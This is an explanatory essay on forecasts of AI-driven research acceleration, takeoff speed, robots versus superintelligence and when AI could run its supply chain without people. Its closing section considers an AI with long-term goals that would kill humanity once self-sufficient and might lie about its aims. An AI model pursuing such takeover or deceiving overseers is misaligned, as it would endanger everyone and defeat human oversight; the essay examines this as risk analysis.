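Records of code avoid some of these problems, but they don't show how useful the code is. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line was as useful as before, standard economic assumptions imply that researchers' total output had more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

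### What METR found at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve instead of asking how busy people feel. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

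The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers unreleased models as well as public ones. The best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

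Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look steeper, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

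METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain why progress had sped up. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes some of the interviews behind this guess. One researcher used to spend a day or two writing the code to test an idea, and now tries more ideas because AI writes the code. Another sometimes gives AI agents ten ideas at once.

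Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The public version includes the curve behind the 1.9, but much less of the support for the 80%. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

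Anthropic had been more cautious about the speed-up in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, though Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for faster research.

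### From 1.9 to 1.7

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration AI had caused, because only that part feeds back into the loop. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9. If AI causes 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Adding the old pace of 1 gives 1.72, which the group rounds to 1.7.

This figure depends on a measurement with a wide range and on a guess. The table applies the same sum to other values:

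| Estimated pace of progress | If AI causes 80% of the extra speed | If AI causes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all companies' models) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 times (low end of the interval) | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 times (high end of the interval) | 2.4 | 1.9 |

When the group recreated *AI 2027* in its current model, AI did not speed up overall progress to 1.7 times the old pace until about April 2027. If the estimate for early November is right, Anthropic reached that pace five months earlier than the scenario predicted, even though uplift had previously been the scenario's weakest prediction.

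### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues released new forecasts. They now focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must match the best human researchers' taste as well as do all the coding. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
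| Extend AI's progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The date based on research taste is September instead of July when the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The calculation assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and doesn't speed up as AI takes over more of the work. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The date based on reported uplift is the latest, even though the group suspects that staff exaggerate the uplift.

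After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected an SAR to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. In both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic. If the company's benchmarks exaggerate its progress, several of the dates are too early. The February date also comes from an unusual procedure, which keeps only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that under a 4% chance, so the filter would keep fewer than 40 of every 1,000 of his simulations. The other forecasters' versions had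 given it an even lower chance.

Those few simulations may be the accurate ones, but a result this unlikely under the model may also mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. Filtering corrects only the model's inputs, not its structure. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the simulations must match a second estimate as well, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

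Others who had expected fast progress reacted in different ways. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, but still thought the AI Futures Project had gone too far. In a reply to the update, Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

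### Why it might take longer

Computing power is the most obvious limit on the loop. An AI company can run a million copies of a good researcher only if it has enough chips, and running the copies leaves fewer chips for their experiments. Todd argues that this is why a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress by less than 1.6 times.

By the same reasoning, a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is a very strong claim. Suppose, for illustration, that half of past progress came from training on more computing power and half from better algorithms, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.4 times as fast as before, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. Researchers would need an uplift of more than 2.4 to achieve that, because their experiments also need chips.

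That is far above Greenblatt's 1.6, but the two estimates may be compatible. If uplift was 1.6 in April and the amount above 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 2.6 by November. If uplift grew more slowly, or if a shortage of chips severely limits experiments, then AI caused much less than 80% of the acceleration.

Some experiments are also slow no matter how many researchers a company has. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at full size can take a long training run. New algorithms improve the next model only once the company has trained it, so better ideas don't speed up research straight away. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its original forecasting model but added it in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Defenders of short timelines accept that such delays exist, but ask why they should add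 up to a decade instead of a year.

Data could be another bottleneck. The model assumes that companies will find or make better training data as quickly as they improve their algorithms. Such data is easiest to produce where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, and harder to produce for tasks like running a laboratory for a year. Lifland guesses that accounting for data properly in the model would make the dates a bit later.

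Benchmarks may also give too favourable a picture. The 1.9 comes mostly from tests with clear goals and checkable answers, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding which question to ask. Anthropic has reported that its models are good at running well-specified experiments but worse than people at choosing goals. There is some evidence that this gap is closing. According to preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the group cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. But those tests also used questions with checkable answers, so they don't cover choices whose value becomes clear only years later.

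Public evidence for the acceleration is weaker than the private evidence. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, but only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can test them. Better public tests may not settle the matter soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

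These objections make the dates less certain in both directions, but they don't show that the loop won't speed up. AI may find a way around a bottleneck that looks important today, such as by finding cheaper experiments. The strongest objection is that a forecast for early 2027 needs AI to acquire the judgement of the best researchers within months, and almost all the public evidence concerns the parts of research that require less judgement.

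### How the group's dates have moved

Since *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project's dates have moved later by years and then earlier again.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for the intelligence explosion | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029, for the Automated Coder | Early 2032, for the Automated Coder |
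| April 2026 | Mid-2028, for the Automated Coder | Mid-2030, for the Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher |

A superhuman coder is slightly more capable than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is more capable than either. The shift in November was larger than it appears from the dates, because the forecasters now expected the harder milestone before their April medians for the easier one.

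The first shift in the forecast came mostly from revisions to the model rather than from disappointing AI progress. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that these revisions had moved the model's median date for full coding automation about three to five years later. The main revision was to how the model represented AI's effect on research, including lower estimates of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

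In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the success of AI coding tools. Claude Code, for example, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would be automated even sooner.

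METR's report had a larger effect because it concerned the quantity that the group had lowered in 2025, how much AI helps before it can do everything. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Three months later, Halstead joined the others in forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

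## Which comes first, and how long between them

Few people have forecast both general-purpose robots and superintelligence, so most claims about which comes first rest on arguments rather than forecast dates. Robots could come first if intelligence has to develop through a body. Superintelligence could come first because software is easier to improve and copy. The two could also arrive close together because each helps to build the other. Much depends on how long takeoff lasts, since a takeoff of a few months would leave robots little time to catch up.

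### Robots first, in the order of evolution

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known forecast in which robots come first. In *Robot* (1999), he expected four generations of general-purpose robots, with computing power roughly matching the brains of progressively cleverer animals.

| Expected by | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Getting around ordinary places and doing programmed chores |
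| 2020 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| 2030 | Monkey | Rehearsing a task in a mental simulation before trying it |
| 2040 | Human | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec expected machines to far surpass humans by 2050, so superintelligence would follow the humanlike robot by about ten years. These dates revised his 1988 forecast, which the AI Futures Project says predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. The group thinks his method of comparing computers with brains has held up surprisingly well.

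The order of Moravec's stages has held up less well. By mid-2026 AI could reason well enough to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, although reasoning was the last ability on his list. No laboratory had yet shown an affordable robot that could get around almost any home, which is close to what he expected of the first generation in 2010.

A stronger argument for robots first is that intelligence needs a body. Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that an intelligent system must ground its ideas in sensing and acting in the physical world. If so, superintelligence could not arrive before capable robots. Language models are strong evidence against a strict version of this claim, because they write software and prove theorems without bodies. A weaker version may still be true. Some knowledge, such as how tightly to hold an egg, may be hard to get from text or video,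 but few of the tasks that define superintelligence depend on it.

### Superintelligence first, because thinking is easier

Moravec also gave the best-known argument for the opposite order. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. Walking therefore feels easier to us than algebra because our brains are much better at it.

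On this view, AI should overtake mathematicians before it overtakes cleaners, and in 2026 it seemed to be doing so. But the paradox describes which problems researchers solved first, and the shortage of robot data could also explain that order. If missing data is the main obstacle, a few years of filming people at work might remove it, but robots could lag for much longer if physical skill is inherently complicated.

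Software is also easier to copy than robots, which each have to be built. This mainly slows the wide use of robots and does little to delay the first one that can do most manual work, since that needs only one body.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is one of the few forecasters to have given dates for both AGI and humanlike robots. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he expected AGI in about 2027 and, by about 2030, humanoid robots able to compete with people at all physical work, including plumbing. This reverses Moravec's order, but Yampolskiy's first date is for AGI, not superintelligence. If superintelligence took more than three years to follow AGI, the robots would arrive before it.

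### Nearly together, if there is time

Humanlike robots and superintelligence might arrive close together, because each would help to build the other. AI already controls the most capable robots, so smarter AI could make existing robots more useful. Robots could build the chip factories and power stations that AI depends on.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help to manufacture more chips. Only the last involves much physical work, and it is the slowest to start. New factories take months or years to build, so robots could contribute little to a takeoff that lasted less than a year, but a great deal to one that lasted five or ten years.

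Superintelligence could improve robots almost as soon as it existed, but robots would need years to speed up the development of superintelligence. The two are most likely to arrive close together if takeoff is slow, or if superintelligence comes first and quickly solves the remaining problems in robotics.

### What Metaculus forecasters say about the gap

Metaculus has a long record of forecasts on how long superintelligence will take to follow weaker AI, but not on which machine will come first. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked for the number of months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. The median was 42 months in late 2024, 33 in October 2025 and 28 at the latest count in 2026. In October 2025 the middle half of the forecast ran from about 9 months to 135 months, or more than 11 years, and that range has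 narrowed only a little since.

Combined with the dates that Metaculus forecasters give elsewhere, these answers imply that superintelligence will arrive ten months before general AI. The robot test in the general AI question doesn't explain the mismatch, because the superintelligence question covers physical tasks too. It requires a system that can match the best humans at any task, either by itself or by designing machines that can. An AI that could design a robot to play professional football could surely design one to pass Metaculus' test.

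The mismatch used to be much bigger. Forecasters once expected general AI in 2038, 11 years after weakly general AI, but expected superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI.

Part of the explanation is that adding two medians usually gives too early a date when forecasts have long tails, because an occasional ten-year delay outweighs many gains of a few months. Another part is that far fewer people have forecast the gap than the dates.

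A third question makes the problem easier to see. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett (2020) asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent "oracle", which only has to answer questions, would arrive. In October 2025 the median forecast was 22 months, shorter than the 33 for superintelligence, as it should be. But the upper quartile was 159 months, two years longer than the 135 for superintelligence, even though a superintelligence could also answer questions. Forecasters have little reason to correct this, since Metaculus has scheduled the oracle question to resolve in 2300.

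The forecasts still give a rough picture of opinion. Most of these forecasters expect the gap to last years rather than weeks, and at least a quarter expect it to last most of a decade or longer.

### What sets the length of takeoff

The AI Futures Model calculates an estimate of the gap rather than relying on people's guesses. It measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Once AI can do all the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of chips for its experiments, and research taste becomes the most important factor.

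Two effects pull against each other. AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, but useful ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance decides whether each doubling of uplift takes more or less time than the one before. If every doubling takes *b* times as long as the last, then:

time for *n* doublings = time for the first × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*)

If the first doubling takes six months, small differences in *b* lead to very different takeoffs:

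| Value of *b* | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 1 (constant pace; simply 10 × 6 months) | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1 year | 13 years |

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* used a value of about 0.7. In the median case of the December 2025 model, the value is 1.2 when only taste improves. The AI Futures Project found that doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations, and that 17% were at least as explosive as *AI 2027*. Takeoff in the full model is faster than the bottom row suggests, because the company keeps adding chips and better coding still helps a little.

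In August 2026, the group added retraining time to its model, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. If training takes two months, a company can't double its uplift every six weeks unless some new AI models more than double it.

Other steps may also have to happen one after another, however many AI researchers are available. The model can't include every such bottleneck, so Brendan Halstead adjusted the results by hand, requiring at least six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of the simulations.

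Hardware mostly affects the slower takeoffs. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will design better chips or speed up their production, which would shorten a takeoff that had stalled for lack of computing power. To allow for this, Halstead also limited the same step to two, five or ten years, or set no limit, giving each of the four options equal probability.

Eli Lifland made similar adjustments in December 2025. They barely changed the chance of a very fast takeoff but greatly raised the chance of one lasting under three years:

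| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's main reasons were that AI could speed up chip production and the wider economy, and that AI researchers could switch to projects that need fewer experiments. He still gave a 40% chance that takeoff would last three years or more, or never finish. Daniel Kokotajlo also shifted some probability towards faster takeoffs, but trusted the model less about takeoff than about dates. He thought disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more than any evidence likely to appear in the following year.

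Lifland and colleagues have since come to consider it a serious possibility that a Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI will both arrive in 2027, which would put them less than a year apart.

### Davidson's estimates

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that software alone could drive takeoff, with no increase in chips, if the returns on research are high enough. Progress can keep accelerating if doubling the total research effort more than doubles how efficiently the software uses its chips. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows unless the company adds chips or people.

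*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. Progress here is measured in years at the recent rate, when both chips and software were improving. Three such years might not be enough to turn a Superhuman AI Researcher into a superintelligence.

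METR's report on Anthropic made Davidson think an explosion more likely, but not by much. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps and asks what the evidence implies for each:

1. Better AI does more useful research work. This step looks much stronger than Davidson had thought.
2. More research work adds to total research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments. This looks only slightly stronger. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck, but chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
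3. More research effort produces better AI. This looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find.

Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. Even with a cap, change would be rapid. At five times today's pace, for example, three years of progress would take about seven months, and ten years of progress would take two years.

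### Why takeoff might take years

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The essay came out in September, before METR's report, which is evidence of a stronger loop. But one company doubling its pace doesn't show that the loop is five times as strong as Naam believed.

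In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added a comparison with work inside AI companies. It reports that the task lengths people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times those that OpenAI's models manage on the company's own research, and 41 times those at Google, both at 80% success. If a benchmark suggests that a model can handle a 40-hour task, the OpenAI ratio implies that it can handle a little over an hour of OpenAI's research. The gap widened between June and October, so performance on real work was not simply trailing the benchmarks by a fixed delay.

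Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. METR found that training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but did not rule out a faster increase in the chips used for experiments. If the supply of those chips grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that progress would speed up by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. Companies whose researchers become more productive have good reason to give them more chips, so Tadepalli thinks this probably happened.

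Some Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the gain over having no AI would be larger.

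Tadepalli's more important objection is that a superhuman AI researcher may not lead quickly to superintelligence. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but did not test whether the resulting AI could master law, management or medicine, which may require data that an AI company can't generate in its own data centre. In Toby Ord's example, a model can attempt 100,000 programming problems and check every answer, but it would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn to run a café in the same way.

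Mowshowitz expects the step to be quick, because an AI that excels at AI research could use that skill to build AI that excels at everything else. The café example is consistent with this. People learn to run cafés after a few mistakes, so learning from much less data is clearly possible, and a superhuman AI researcher would work on finding out how. The disagreement is about how long that discovery would take, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

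### Why two dates can't simply be subtracted

It is tempting to take a date for robots, take a date for superintelligence and call the difference the gap. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which AI progresses fast and one in which it progresses slowly:

| World | Superintelligence | Robots | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2028 | 2030 | Superintelligence, by 2 years |
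| Slow | 2045 | 2038 | Robots, by 7 years |
| Average of the two | Mid-2036 | Early 2034 | Robots, by 2.5 years |

On average, humanlike robots arrive 2.5 years before superintelligence, but in half the cases they arrive after it. A government that planned for the average gap would be wrong whether robots came first or second.

If the chance of the fast world rises to 60%, robots still come first on average, by 1.6 years, because their seven-year lead in the slow world outweighs their two-year lag in the fast one. But the median dates are now in the opposite order, 2028 for superintelligence and 2030 for robots. Robots come first on average until the chance of the fast world reaches 78%.

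The gap also depends on how closely the two dates move together. The example assumes that whatever speeds up superintelligence also speeds up robots. If the two were independent, superintelligence could arrive early and robots late, and the gap could be two, seven, ten or 15 years. The average date for each machine and the average lead of 2.5 years would stay the same.

The speed of takeoff may also depend on when it starts, but it's unclear how, so adding a typical takeoff length to a typical starting date can be misleading. In the December 2025 simulations, early dates tended to go with fast takeoffs. Among runs that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a more explosive takeoff than *AI 2027*, about twice the share in all runs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because if the breakthrough came late, companies would have far more computing power by then and takeoff might be extremely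 fast.

Combining dates from different people is even riskier. Brooks expects robot hands to remain poor beyond 2036. Combined with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, that suggests superintelligence will come first by many years. But the AI Impacts survey points to superintelligence in about 2077, which leaves decades for robots to arrive first. The survey also asked about superintelligence only as a step after machines beat people at every task, including physical ones, so respondents could not place it before capable robots.

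A better method is to ask the same forecaster which machine will come first, and then how the answer would change if superintelligence arrived in, say, 2028. On the evidence so far, an early superintelligence would probably arrive before robots did most manual work, because factories would have too little time to build them. If superintelligence still hasn't arrived in the 2040s, robots will have had two more decades to improve and could easily come first.

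Neither humanlike robots nor superintelligence has to arrive all at once. Ord lists assuming that capabilities arrive together as a common mistake in AI forecasting. AI could outclass every mathematician for years before it outclassed a good café manager, and robots could unload trucks long before they could rewire a house. Robots might replace a removal firm's crew before superintelligence exists, but still be unable to replace electricians years after it arrives.

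## Whether superintelligence without robots would still need people

If superintelligence arrives before capable robots, people will still be running its power stations, repairing its data centres and making its chips. Some writers find this reassuring, because an AI that killed the people it depended on would soon stop working too. Whether they are right depends on how long AI would need people and whether needing them would stop it from doing harm.

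### What AI would have to do for itself

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on people. AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The milestone covers machinery as well as software, so an AI clever enough to run a power station is not self-sufficient if people still run all the power stations.

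Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes the work AI would have to do to survive without people. Just to keep running, it would need robots to maintain its power supply and the buildings that house its chips. At first it could multiply by making its software more efficient and running more copies on the same chips. To multiply further, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto them, and build new data centres and power stations. Over centuries it would also have to replace raw materials that run out and survive hazards such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

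Some of these jobs are far more urgent than others. A data centre needs electricity constantly but can run for years without new chips, which last about five to seven years according to AI Impacts. If each chip lasts six years and the chips' ages are evenly spread, half will still work after three years without replacements. An AI that could keep the power on would therefore have some time to learn how to make chips.

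### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient by early 2036, and might be within five years. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

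A later post in Planned Obsolescence explains how Cotra expects AI to get there. It divides automation into three levels, according to what would happen if all the people in an industry stopped working.

| Level | If all the people left |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines would still produce something, however slowly |
| Parity | Output would fall, but by less than if all the AI were switched off |
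| Supremacy | Output would rise |

Computers have reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner only makes them play worse. Machines haven't reached adequacy in farming, because tractors can't grow crops without people. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI should be able to learn physical skills from far less data than today's robots need. It could then spread through mines, factories and power stations as fast as companies could build machines for it to control.

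That would leave about five years for the physical part before 2036. Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI population would need millions of robot bodies. In Denain and Rivière's production scenario, factories could make about 7.5 million humanoids in the three years after a jump in demand, so five years might be enough if the robots worked well.

Lee doubts that they would. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots needed no great breakthrough, and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back.

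The two also disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoids. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their hands are far worse than human ones and that their bodies wear out too soon. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs within days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

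As a hypothetical example, if each robot broke down once a week and a person needed four hours to repair it, a million robots would keep about 71,000 people busy every day. But if robots could do the same repairs at the same speed, working 20 hours a day, about 3% of them could maintain the rest. Frequent breakdowns would make robots expensive, but people would be essential for repairs only if robots couldn't do them.

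AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoids. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, and she finds it hard to be confident that the chance of this is low. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Neither of them has much evidence about how fast this could happen, since both the superintelligence and the technology it would invent are hypothetical.

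### A chip factory with nobody in it

Chip factories are a hard test for self-sufficiency because workers have never written down much of the knowledge needed to run them. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

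Cotra has two replies. Companies could train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Or AI could become so good at learning that it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first approach doesn't require superintelligence, but companies would have to do the training before the workers leave.

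Lee also questions how profitable replacing the staff would be. It would save their salaries, but the gain might be modest if the machines ran no faster without them. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so the main gain would come from being able to open more factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that expertise is scarcer than manual labor.

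Chipmakers seem to think automating their factories is worth trying. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, reports that Samsung wants to fully automate its chip factories, or "fabs", by the end of the decade. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, writes that the three rivals have reportedly agreed on how to charge the mobile robots in their fabs. GlobalFoundries will start testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026).

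These plans are much further along for some jobs than for others. The inspection figures below come from Nexithon Technologies' *Atlas Enters a Chip Fab Four Years After Spot Learned the Route* (2026), and the point about maintenance comes from Wang's *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (2026).

| Job in the fab | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting pumps and gas lines | Two four-legged robots in Singapore made over 90,000 inspections in about seven months; Boston Dynamics reports that 99% of missions succeeded |
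| Diagnosing faults | Samsung shares live data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, so that they can find some faults without a visit |
| Preventive maintenance | Samsung's expected first target for its new robot team; still depends heavily on engineers |
| General work by a humanoid | GlobalFoundries has announced a trial but no list of tasks |

If a pump underneath the cleanroom started to fail, a four-legged robot could notice the problem on its rounds, and AI could compare the readings with earlier failures and order a new pump. Another robot would then have to isolate the gas line, undo the fittings in a cramped space, swap the pumps and check for leaks. Robots are still worst at this kind of handling. Someone or something would then have to restart the production machine and adjust it until the chips came out right, which would require Lee's tacit knowledge.

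The hardest people to replace are therefore probably the maintenance engineers and the suppliers' specialists, who handle problems that the routine systems can't. Even a fab that didn't need them would depend on other factories for parts such as new pumps, and those factories would have their own staff, suppliers and machines to repair.

### How many people AI would need

AI could depend on far fewer people long before it could do without them altogether. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and thinks thousands might be enough with millions of robots. Those people might not need any expertise if they wore cameras and earpieces and AI told them what to do. Lee thinks this arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots could take over all the work, if people were willing to put up with it.

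But Lee thinks thousands is much too low, because the leftover jobs are scattered. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%. Globaia's map of the AI supply chain shows about 400 sites, including mines, fabs and other plants. If each needed 100 people, the total would be 40,000, which is closer to Cotra's figure than to the millions Lee has in mind. Those sites buy parts and services from a great many places that aren't on the map, though.

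Cotra would like researchers to settle this by counting the people the whole chain needs and tracking how that number falls. Within two or three years, she would also look at how fast robot hands improve, how many humanoids factories make and whether robots cope better with changes in their surroundings. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would give a later date for the robot path.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in numbers would persuade him that he was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If specialised machines took over many more jobs but humanoids remained rare, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take it as a sign that companies were automating 95% to 99% of each job and still hiring someone for the rest.

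### Whether dependence would keep people safe

The AI Impacts post argues that an AI which killed everyone today would probably be killing itself. An AI with long-term goals would want to survive to pursue them, so it would first have to make sure it could run its whole supply chain without people. It couldn't be confident of that without practising. People would find it much easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture than to work out whether it was lying about its aims.

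In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, lists four things AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to carry on without human support. His team concluded that an attempt without all four would fail.

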